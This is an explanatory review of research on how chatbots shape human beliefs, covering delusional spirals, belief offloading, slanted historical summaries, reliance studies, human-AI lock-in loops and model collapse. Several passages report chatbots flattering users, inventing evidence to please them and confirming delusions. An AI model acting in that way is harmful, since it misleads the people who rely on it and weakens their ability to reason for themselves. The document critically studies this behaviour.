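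Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never flatters to one that always does. They counted the conversations in which the user ever became 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. With a chatbot that could invent evidence, the rate was significantly higher even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached one half when every reply was. Replies that are always sycophantic contain no information about vaccines, so the user becomes convinced of whichever opinion she happened to voice first.

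A chatbot that invented evidence at random caused fewer spirals than one that invented it to please the user, because its errors did not follow the user's opinions. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true reports also reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. Making chatbots more factual would therefore help less than one might expect if they still choose facts to suit the user.

### What it helps to know about the flattery

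In the small example, the user could avoid the problem if she knew exactly how the chatbot selects its reports. She would know that it reports danger 84 per cent of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 64 per cent of the time if they are safe, so a report of danger would multiply her odds by only 1.31. A report of safety would multiply them by 0.44. That is much stronger evidence than before, because a chatbot that selects for danger reports safety only when it has found nothing else. The same 16 reports of danger and 9 of safety would leave her about 5 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous.

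Real users don't know exactly how often a chatbot flatters them. The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and how it would flatter her, but has to work out from its replies how often it does so. Her awareness made spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy. But when the chatbot could invent evidence and between 10 and 50 per cent of its replies were sycophantic, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent, the flattery became obvious enough that she stopped trusting the chatbot. She was then safer from false certainty but learned little about vaccines, because she had no reliable source.

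A chatbot limited to true reports misled an informed user more often than one that invented evidence. The researchers suspect that selective reporting is harder to detect statistically than invention. Someone who checks every statement will catch an invented study but not a true one that the chatbot left out.

Probability theory also limits how often an ideal reasoner can be misled. If she starts at even odds and her assumptions about the chatbot are right on average, she can become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. That limit is an average over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Knowing about sycophancy therefore removes most of the danger for an ideal reasoner, although even a small rate would affect many people if a billion used the product.

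Real people may benefit less from a warning. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. Other research cited in the paper found that some people become sceptical when they notice flattery, while others find it acceptable or even welcome.

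People who are less rational than the researchers' ideal user could still resist better than she does if they give chatbots little weight or ask a doctor. The ideal user has no source except the chatbot, and in the basic version of the model she trusts it completely, so she is not the upper limit on resistance that the researchers take her to be. The model shows that careful reasoning is not enough protection, but it cannot predict how many people will be misled. The Human Line Project, which collects reports of such spirals, had documented almost 300 cases by the time of the paper, but it had no count of similar conversations that ended harmlessly.

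### How sycophantic are the chatbots people use?

The experiments on sycophancy matter more if ordinary chatbots often flatter people, and one study suggests they do. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. They compared the models' replies to 3,027 general requests for advice with replies from people, mostly popular Reddit answers or advice from professional columnists. The people endorsed the asker's actions 39 per cent of the time, and Cheng and colleagues report that the models' average was 48 per cent higher. Judging by the paper's charts, they seem to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87 per cent.

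That rate leaves out every reply that was neutral or only implied approval. For a typical model, about 885 of the 3,027 replies took a clear enough position to count. When chatbots do take a side, they seem to side with the user far more often than people do, but this doesn't mean they endorse nearly everything people tell them. By the same measure, the models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of problematic actions, such as lying about when one had sent some documents.

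A third test used 2,000 posts in which the Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models cleared the poster in 51 per cent of cases. They had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have cleared about half the posters too. The result shows that the models were poor at recognising fault by the forum's standards, but it does not by itself show a bias towards the user. That would also require knowing how often the models blamed posters whom the forum had cleared.

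Measured rates of sycophancy also depend on what a test counts as sycophantic. A 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues found rates of 50 to 70 per cent across a range of leading models, which Chandra and colleagues cite only as a rough guide to how often a reply is sycophantic. Companies have released many models since, so these rates apply better to the chatbots of 2025 than to those of late 2026.

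In the live study on personal conflicts, the researchers told one chatbot to flatter users, which could have made it unrealistically sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues checked this and found that it endorsed users' actions about as often as the leading commercial models did. The study's disapproving chatbot was much less typical of real products.

Most of these experiments measured people's views straight after a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, one of which followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. The researchers found that sycophantic AI gave people immediate emotional support but changed how they approached their closest relationships. The three-week trial examined relationships rather than certainty, so it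 cannot show whether a belief that hardens during a chat is still as firm a month later. It does suggest that AI could entrench views indirectly, because people who find their friends more tiring to talk to may hear less from those most likely to disagree with them.

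## What happens when people let an AI settle questions for them?

A sycophantic chatbot strengthens opinions people already have. People also ask chatbots about things they have no opinion on yet, and adopt the answer. This saves time, and the answer may be better than any they could have worked out themselves. But they may then hold a belief they can't explain.

### When a belief counts as offloaded

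Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using something outside one's head to save mental effort, such as writing down a phone number. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a special case, in which an AI system takes over part of the work of forming, keeping or revising a belief. They set three conditions:

1. The person holds the belief at least partly because of what the AI produced.
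2. The person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. The belief continues to guide the person later and in other situations.

Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It recommends Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually starts to identify with a "posh" crowd, although their own values would have led them to the cheaper Aldi. If the chatbot had compared the two shops on price, quality and distance and left the choice to the newcomer, they would have handed over only the search. The researchers call this delegation, because the person still decides what to believe.

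The paper's threshold for offloading is not entirely clear. It first requires all three conditions, then allows that the first two may be enough, so offloading is probably best treated as a matter of degree. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often offloading happens, but it explains how one offloaded belief can lead to many others. Someone who lets a chatbot decide which newspapers are reliable may then take hundreds of beliefs from those newspapers without consulting the chatbot again.

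Everyone relies on experts, and the three conditions also fit a patient who accepts a diagnosis of diabetes, takes the tablets and still thinks of herself as diabetic ten years later. Guingrich and colleagues try to distinguish relying on an expert from relying on AI. They argue that a human witness passes on a belief, while an AI generates or frames a claim that the user would not have produced alone, but the patient would not have produced her diagnosis alone either.

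Doctors and chatbots give people different grounds for trust. A doctor's authority is limited to medicine and based on training and a licence, and a second doctor can challenge it. A chatbot answers medical, moral and political questions in much the same tone, and a second chatbot often gives a similar answer for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is true. Relying on an expert is reasonable when a person has grounds for trusting that expert on that kind of question and knows roughly where the trust should stop. Many people who let a chatbot settle their beliefs probably lack both the grounds for trust and a sense of its limits.

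### The effort of changing one's mind

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues in *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025) that AI can make beliefs harder to revise. Epistemic agency is people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. It is close to epistemic autonomy, the ability to form, check and revise beliefs by one's own reasoning.

Coeckelbergh adapts an example about Claire, who grew up in a racist community and believes that white people are superior. She learns that no scientific evidence supports this and wants to give the belief up. AI could make this harder through propaganda targeted at her or social media algorithms that keep her in an epistemic bubble. It could also make statistics easier to find than explanations. Claire might see that skin colour correlates with success in her society and keep her belief, although the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

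She is still free to change her mind, but keeping the belief takes no effort, and AI has made changing it harder. Coeckelbergh compares this to a supermarket that puts organic food in a prominent place, which influences what shoppers buy without forbidding anything.

The argument relies on a thought experiment and is mostly about social media. A chatbot could also reduce the effort, since Claire could ask why the correlation exists and read about the effects of discrimination a few seconds later. But the point about effort does apply to offloaded beliefs. Someone who has reasoned her way to a conclusion knows her reasons for it, so she can notice when one of them fails. If she had taken the conclusion from a chatbot, she would have to work out the reasons from the beginning or ask the chatbot again.

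### The case for deferring

A person who insists on judging everything for herself will often be wrong. Suppose she answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, a chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in every 100, and the chatbot will be right in 27 of those cases and she will be right in 7. Unless she can tell which 7, overruling the chatbot will make her less accurate, and she would do better to accept its answers and give her attention to something else.

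Losing a skill by relying on AI may not matter. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. They point out that people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS are not meaningfully worse off. They also don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since children reasonably defer to parents and patients to doctors.

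The argument for deferring to a reliable chatbot is strong for questions with checkable answers, such as whether two drugs interact. It is much weaker for questions such as what prisons are for, because nobody has an answer key to score the chatbot against, so a figure like "90 per cent reliable" has no clear meaning. Even for factual questions, the user needs some idea of how reliable the chatbot is on that subject.

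The same numbers are also a reason for her to form a view before she asks. The chatbot is right about 95 per cent of the time when its answer matches hers (63 cases out of 66), but only about 79 per cent of the time when they disagree (27 out of 34). If she never works out her own answer, she will be right just as often overall, but she won't know which answers to check.

### Accurate summaries that shift opinions

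A chatbot can get its facts right and still influence opinions through what it emphasises. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* with 1,912 Americans recruited to match the population on several characteristics. Everyone read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, which involved 65,000 workers, and the student protests of 1968 that led to university departments of Ethnic Studies.

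The researchers randomly assigned people to read summaries from Wikipedia or one of three versions written by GPT-4o. For the default version, they told the model only to act as a "historian and teacher". For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to adopt. All the versions were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

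| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries therefore made opinions slightly more liberal, although nobody had asked for a slant or told the model to change people's minds. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended towards liberal framing for similar events, even without the instruction to act as a historian.

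The effect of the default summaries is small and somewhat fragile. It was statistically significant for the whole sample but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within each group. Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline, so the experiment shows that the two sources lead to different opinions but not which source is closer to a fair account.

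Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, said they deliberately chose little-known events and would probably have found no effect with famous ones such as the September 11 attacks (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). That makes the finding more relevant to offloading, because people are most likely to accept a chatbot's account of something they know little about. Checking the chatbot's facts wouldn't protect them, since the facts were correct.

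Nobody has tested whether such shifts add up over years of use. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, so some accumulation is plausible. Even so, a slant that moves everyone equally changes a country's average opinion without making its people more alike. The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts.

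### What people hand over in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for harmful kinds of deference in about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Researchers can rarely tell someone's real values from a transcript, so the study mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects.

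A Claude model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales. At the severe end, Claude confirmed a user's delusions or invented information, the user systematically left moral judgements to Claude, or the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
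|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic partner and sent the messages unchanged. Others asked it to decide who was right in a quarrel.

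The users mostly sought these judgments themselves, asking "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and seldom questioned the reply. Anthropic concludes that making Claude less sycophantic is necessary but would not be enough.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's judgements or scripts, and these users often expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they had not found out the beliefs were false.

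In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. People may have started confiding in Claude more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### How far to trust the classifier

The rates are rough because a model classified the conversations. The researchers found that more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of human ratings, but this is a lenient test when there are only four levels. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all but the severe cases, which matter most.

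Rare categories are also easy to overcount. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of a measured rate of 1 in 1,300. The study probably missed some cases too, because a smaller model first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant. In tests, that model discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any of the study's measures. A Claude model judging Claude's replies may also miss the same problems Claude missed when writing them.

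Single conversations show little of what happens afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They consider these figures minimums, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The study also can't measure belief offloading in general. A user who repeats Claude's sound argument about tax policy without understanding it has offloaded a belief, but the conversation would probably be rated "none" for reality distortion.

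### Does reliance weaken reasoning?

Someone who could have reasoned through a question loses little by letting an AI settle it once. The larger worry is that people who do this habitually will become less able to reason when they need to. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans that looked for such an effect.

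Some participants worked through problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the others worked alone. In the two experiments on fractions, the assistant already had each solution, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem, which the researchers took as a sign of giving up. The table shows the results for those three problems.

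| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI / no AI | Skipped: had AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. As a result, the AI group lost only 6 of its 191 people, while the other group lost 43 of 163. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with easy problems before the AI was available. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the reading experiment, both differences were significant. Nobody's pay depended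 on correct answers, so people may persist more when something is at stake.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the 77 per cent solved by people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who said they had ignored it solved 89 per cent, even though they had worked unaided, like the group without AI. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

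Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder than it used to. A simpler explanation for much of the result might be lack of practice, because people who copied answers had done fewer problems themselves. If so, the AI mostly kept people from developing a skill, which would be a greater concern for children than for adults who already have it.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the effect might disappear by the next day. For evidence over longer periods, Liu and colleagues cite two trials with students. In one, by Hamsa Bastani and others, high-school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it, but a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. In the other, André Barcaui found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. The results all suggest some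 harm from getting answers directly, but they differ on whether people also give up sooner and how much of that harm a better design can prevent.

Working with fractions and taking reading tests are also quite different from deciding what to believe. None of these experiments measured whether people became worse at weighing rival views, and none followed them for years.

### When deference widens understanding

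Suppose someone is thinking about what prisons are for. She asks a chatbot how often released prisoners reoffend under different kinds of sentence, checks the source of the figures, which she could not have gathered herself, and accepts them. She uses the time she saved to consider whether reforming offenders matters more than deterring others, and asks for the best case for each. She has deferred on facts that other people can check, and she now understands more of the question.

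The other person asks which purpose is most important, reads that it is deterrence, and repeats this for years. When a friend objects that longer sentences may deter very few people, he can't tell whether that weakens his view, because he never knew the reasons for it. He might dismiss the objection or abandon the view, but without a good reason for either. He could also ask the chatbot again, but if its developer has since replaced the model and the answer is different, he won't know whether the evidence has changed or only the training.

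He can still repair much of this by asking what the conclusion depends on, what the best objection is and what evidence would change it, then trying to explain the answers without help. Those questions take a few minutes, so he can't ask them about everything. They are most worthwhile for beliefs that support many others, such as which sources to trust, and for questions of value, where he can't point to the chatbot's record of being right.

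## Can people and AI systems lock each other into shared false beliefs?

Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer may repeat it to friends, post it online or bring it up in a later conversation with the chatbot. Developers train new models on text like this, so an answer can return to the model it came from looking like a human opinion. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. The paper argues that the way companies develop AI has hidden effects on people's ideas, and that these effects could become dangerous as they spread through society, though early action might reverse them.

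Several of the same researchers then studied this loop with a mathematical model, a simulation and data from real conversations. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that the loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. This lock-in only requires people and AI to treat echoes of their own views as independent evidence, so it can happen without any flattery.

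### How people count the same evidence twice

In the model, a group of people and an AI try to estimate a number, such as the percentage of released prisoners who commit another crime within two years. In each round, every participant makes a measurement that is right on average but noisy. A participant's private belief is the average of their own measurements so far. The precision of that belief, one divided by its variance, measures how certain the participant is. If each measurement has a precision of 1, a private belief has a precision of 10 after 10 rounds and 100 after 100.

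Participants also hear from others, and they form an aggregate belief by averaging what they hear with their private belief, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose a woman estimates 40 per cent from her own measurements, with a precision of 3, and hears a report of 60 per cent with a precision of 1. Her aggregate belief is (3 × 40 + 1 × 60) / 4 = 45 per cent, with a precision of 4. This method is correct if the two estimates rest on separate evidence.

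People often discount what they hear, so the model multiplies the precision of each report by a trust value. At a trust of 0.1, a report with a precision of 50 counts as 5. The trust matrix, W, is a table of these values with a row for each listener and a column for each speaker. For a group of N − 1 users who talk to one AI and never to each other, the table contains only zeros and two other numbers:

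- λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief. It represents how strongly developers train the AI on people's preferences.
- λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI.

Participants can see only one another's aggregate beliefs, which leads to double counting. The woman tells the AI her figure of 45 per cent, and the AI combines it with the other users' figures and reports the result. She treats the result as an outside opinion and adds it to her own measurements, although it is partly based on them. She becomes more confident, and the AI learns from her updated belief in the next round. Qiu and colleagues think this happens in practice, because developers treat users' preferences as if AI had not influenced them, and users see chatbots as objective third parties.

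### When the echo outgrows the evidence

Suppose that every user's precision rises by one unit. The AI hears from N − 1 users and gives each a weight of λ₁, so its precision rises by (N − 1)λ₁ in the next round. Each user then gives the AI's report a weight of λ₂, so a round later her precision rises again by:

R = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

One unit of confidence therefore becomes R units after a full trip around the loop. Qiu and colleagues derive R from the spectral radius of W, the factor by which the loop multiplies confidence per round in the long run. A full trip takes two rounds, so R is the square of the spectral radius.

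Each echo is weaker than the one before if R is below 1, and stronger if R is above 1. When R is below 1, the original unit of confidence grows to at most 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) units, and new measurements gradually bring everyone to the truth. The loop can even be useful in this case, because the AI passes on what other people have measured.

The table shows what happens with 100 users and one AI (N = 101).

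| Trust in each direction | R | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | Beliefs converge on the truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | Beliefs converge on the truth, but people are overconfident |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | Beliefs settle on a false value |

At a trust of 0.11, shared confidence eventually grows by about 10 per cent per round, a rate that multiplies it by almost 14,000 over 100 rounds. A user's private evidence grows linearly, so after 100 rounds it is only 100 times what it was after the first. New measurements therefore eventually have almost no effect on the belief, and it stops changing. In all 15 numerical simulations that Qiu and colleagues ran with R at 1.1, the group settled on a false value.

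### How false is a locked-in belief?

Above the threshold, according to the theorem, the group has no chance of settling on exactly the true value. (The theorem as printed refers to private beliefs, but those always approach the truth, and the proof is about aggregate beliefs.) The theorem does not specify how large the error will be. A group that settled a thousandth of a percentage point away from the truth would also count as locked in to a false belief.

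Under the model's equations, when R is 1.21, each round of measurements counts about 9 per cent less towards the final belief than the round before. Because this decline is gradual, the final belief is about as accurate as an average of roughly the first 20 rounds. If the participants' errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the typical error in the final belief is about 3 per cent of that in a single measurement. If single measurements are usually off by about 10 percentage points, the group ends up about 0.3 points from the truth. People will be far too confident in the final belief, but it is accurate enough for most purposes.

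Shared errors do not cancel out. Suppose everyone's first ten measurements come from the same faulty report and are 10 points too high, while the later ones are sound. Those ten rounds have about 61 per cent of the total weight, so the group's belief stays about 6 points too high forever. A person who ignored the AI and averaged her own measurements would be 1 point too high after 100 rounds and 0.1 points too high after 1,000.

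A stronger loop gives more weight to early evidence. If the AI and its 100 users trusted each other completely, R would be 100 and the first round or two would almost entirely determine the group's final belief. Even then, if people's errors were independent, the group would be off by only about a tenth of a typical measurement error. A serious error therefore requires either a bias many people share from the start or a strong loop among too few people for their mistakes to average out.

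The threshold may also be harder to cross than it looks. A developer can't give each of a billion users a tenth of the weight of the AI's own evidence, so R need not keep growing with the number of users, as it would if trust were fixed. If training gives all the users together the weight of one person, then λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and R equals λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow. For example, a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private discussion with five friends.

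### What weakens the loop

Users can lower λ₂ by discounting what the AI tells them, and they seem able to do this when they can check the results. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models were very good at persuading people about scientific reasoning questions, even when arguing for false claims. When people received outside feedback, they relied less on an adviser that had been unhelpful. Nobody can provide that kind of feedback on a question such as what prisons are for.

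Trust can also grow for the wrong reasons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant fits a user's past preferences so well that she trusts it and uses it more. Its growing influence then keeps her tied to those preferences. If the assistant is also sycophantic, she may not notice that it no longer suits her.

Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from people as things that work against lock-in. An AI might, for example, learn mathematics by practising on problems with checkable answers. In the model, though, extra evidence that arrives at a steady rate doesn't change R. It can make the final belief more accurate, but confidence still grows exponentially and eventually outweighs that evidence. To prevent lock-in, independent knowledge has to replace users' opinions in training, which lowers λ₁,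 or give users a reason to doubt the AI, which lowers λ₂.

Developers could also train models to give less weight to reports that only repeat earlier ones. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested this training in a loop where simulated people passed on the AI's reports for three rounds without adding evidence. On average, the training reduced drift and related errors by 65 to 77 per cent in Qwen models and by 79 to 91 per cent in Microsoft's Phi models. Using this outside a simulation would require some way of knowing where people got their opinions, which they often don't remember.

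### A simulated group with one adviser

The mathematical model treats beliefs as numbers. Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents, each standing in for a person, held opinions in ordinary language. Another AI acted as an authority the agents could consult. All of them ran on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model.

The researchers took four topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. The topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority received the group's opinions and gave its own, and the agents updated theirs. Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

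On all four topics, the agents' opinions became more alike and ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9, and opinions were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. The general pattern held in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

The convergence is plausible, but the instructions may explain some of the extremism. The researchers told agents to take an "unambiguous stance" and not to call the issue complex. They also limited each belief to fewer than ten words, which left little room for qualified opinions. All the agents ran on the same model, so they may have drifted towards its leanings. Running the simulation with an authority that never saw the group's opinions would show how much of the change came from the feedback loop.

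The simulation introduced no new evidence about the topics, so it could not test whether a group would resist the truth. Qiu and colleagues say future simulations should include such evidence, because lock-in means people fail to respond to it.

### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models on a site that offered access to ChatGPT. The data covers about a year and includes several versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, with a four-month gap for GPT-4. They removed 97,809 conversations, most of which seemed to come from automated use.

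The researchers used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with narrow concepts inside broader clusters. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts and found the smallest cluster that contained both. Larger clusters generally indicate that the conversations cover a wider range of ideas. The main analysis used only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

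If the loop narrows what people think about, the diversity of their messages should fall over time. It fell for GPT-4 users but rose for GPT-3.5-turbo users, and both changes were statistically significant. When the researchers included concepts of every kind, diversity fell for both groups.

They also checked whether trends changed suddenly when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on that date could be evidence that the new model caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three switches they could test.

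The evidence was weaker when the researchers followed individuals. They studied the most active 1 per cent of users and allowed for factors such as language, date and how far each person was through their period of use. Diversity was lower after version changes in all six analyses, but only two results were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

More seriously, these measures count concepts rather than opinions. People arguing for and against the death penalty use many of the same concepts, so the diversity score might not change even if everyone came to agree about it. The score could also fall because people started using ChatGPT for a narrower set of tasks. Among less active users, diversity rose with greater use, possibly because they were discovering new things to do with ChatGPT or because people who found it unhelpful had stopped using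 it.

A shift in the trend after a version change also doesn't show that the new model had learned its users' opinions. The trend may have shifted because the new version was better at certain tasks or refused certain requests. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred and describe the findings as early-stage evidence. The models are several generations old, so newer conversations could show a different pattern.

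### When AI exaggerates people's mistakes

Shared early errors do the most damage in the lock-in model, and an AI can amplify them. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (December 2024). They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder and half were happier, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

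The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those answers. It answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. When they trained it on the correct answers, its bias was 1 per cent and its accuracy was 96 per cent, so the network could do the task well.

The exaggeration came from noise in people's answers. If 53 of every 100 answers are "more sad" and nothing in the faces helps to predict which ones, the most accurate strategy is to answer "more sad" every time. The network did this when the researchers gave it random answers with the same slight bias. When they gave it accurate answers with the same bias, it didn't exaggerate the bias. An AI may therefore exaggerate people's biases most on questions that people answer inconsistently.

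A new group of people then did the task with the network as an adviser. They answered first, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for people who saw another person's answers. More importantly, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50 per cent before the network was introduced to 61 per cent in the last block of trials. The bias did not grow in a chain made up only of people.

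Both the AI's answers and people's belief that they came from an AI mattered. The final figure was 55 per cent both when the researchers told people that the network was a person and when they presented a person's answers as an AI's. In a different task, people estimated what share of dots was moving to the right. An accurate algorithm improved their estimates over time, so the same kind of learning can also correct people. But people underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

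Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent showed White men. After seeing these pictures, people more often picked a White man from a set of photographs as the likely financial manager.

More recent evidence suggests that large models also exaggerate biases. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o and other models judged people's competence from their faces with a larger bias than human participants did. This is one step in the loop, from people to an AI. In the sad-face experiment, Glickman and Sharot tested that step and the next, from the AI to other people, but never trained a new network on the second group's answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether the bias would keep growing, level off or shrink after another round.

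### How rare ideas can disappear

A feedback loop can also cause a population to lose ideas without convincing anyone of a falsehood. Model collapse can occur when developers train models on text written by earlier models. If a view appears in one text in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 texts will miss it about 37 per cent of the time, and a model trained only on that sample has no examples of the view to learn from. Rare material therefore tends to disappear first, and after many rounds of training the output can differ greatly from the original data.

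*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) reproduces an example from Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the term "model collapse". They gave successive generations of a small language model the same passage about medieval church towers to continue. The original model wrote about architecture, but the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Sampling is one cause of model collapse, but *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* notes that models may also be unable to represent the training data fully or learn it accurately, and that larger models and datasets can make the problem worse.

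Developers can reduce the risk by keeping older human writing in the training data or filtering out AI-written text. But filtering cannot catch everything. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which studies models that retrieve documents they wrote, gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes an article about its choices. Software that detects AI text would not flag the article, because a person wrote it, but the ideas are still the model's. Writers who all rely on Google's top results create a similar problem, although AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

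Peterson's own model is a test of whether people would notice what they were missing and look for it. In each round, 25 people choose between learning from the full range of knowledge, using a cheaper AI and not learning anything. Knowledge is modelled as a bell curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In the main version, the AI provides only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, which leaves out more than two-fifths of the total. Public knowledge is an estimate of the curve based on the latest 100 samples, and people earn more if their sample brings that estimate closer to the true curve. They therefore earn more for finding a rare idea when such ideas have been neglected.

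Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, for identical curves, to 1, for curves that do not overlap. After nine generations, he found:

| Price of the AI option | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| Same as full learning | 0.09 |
| 20 per cent cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50 per cent cheaper | 0.40 |

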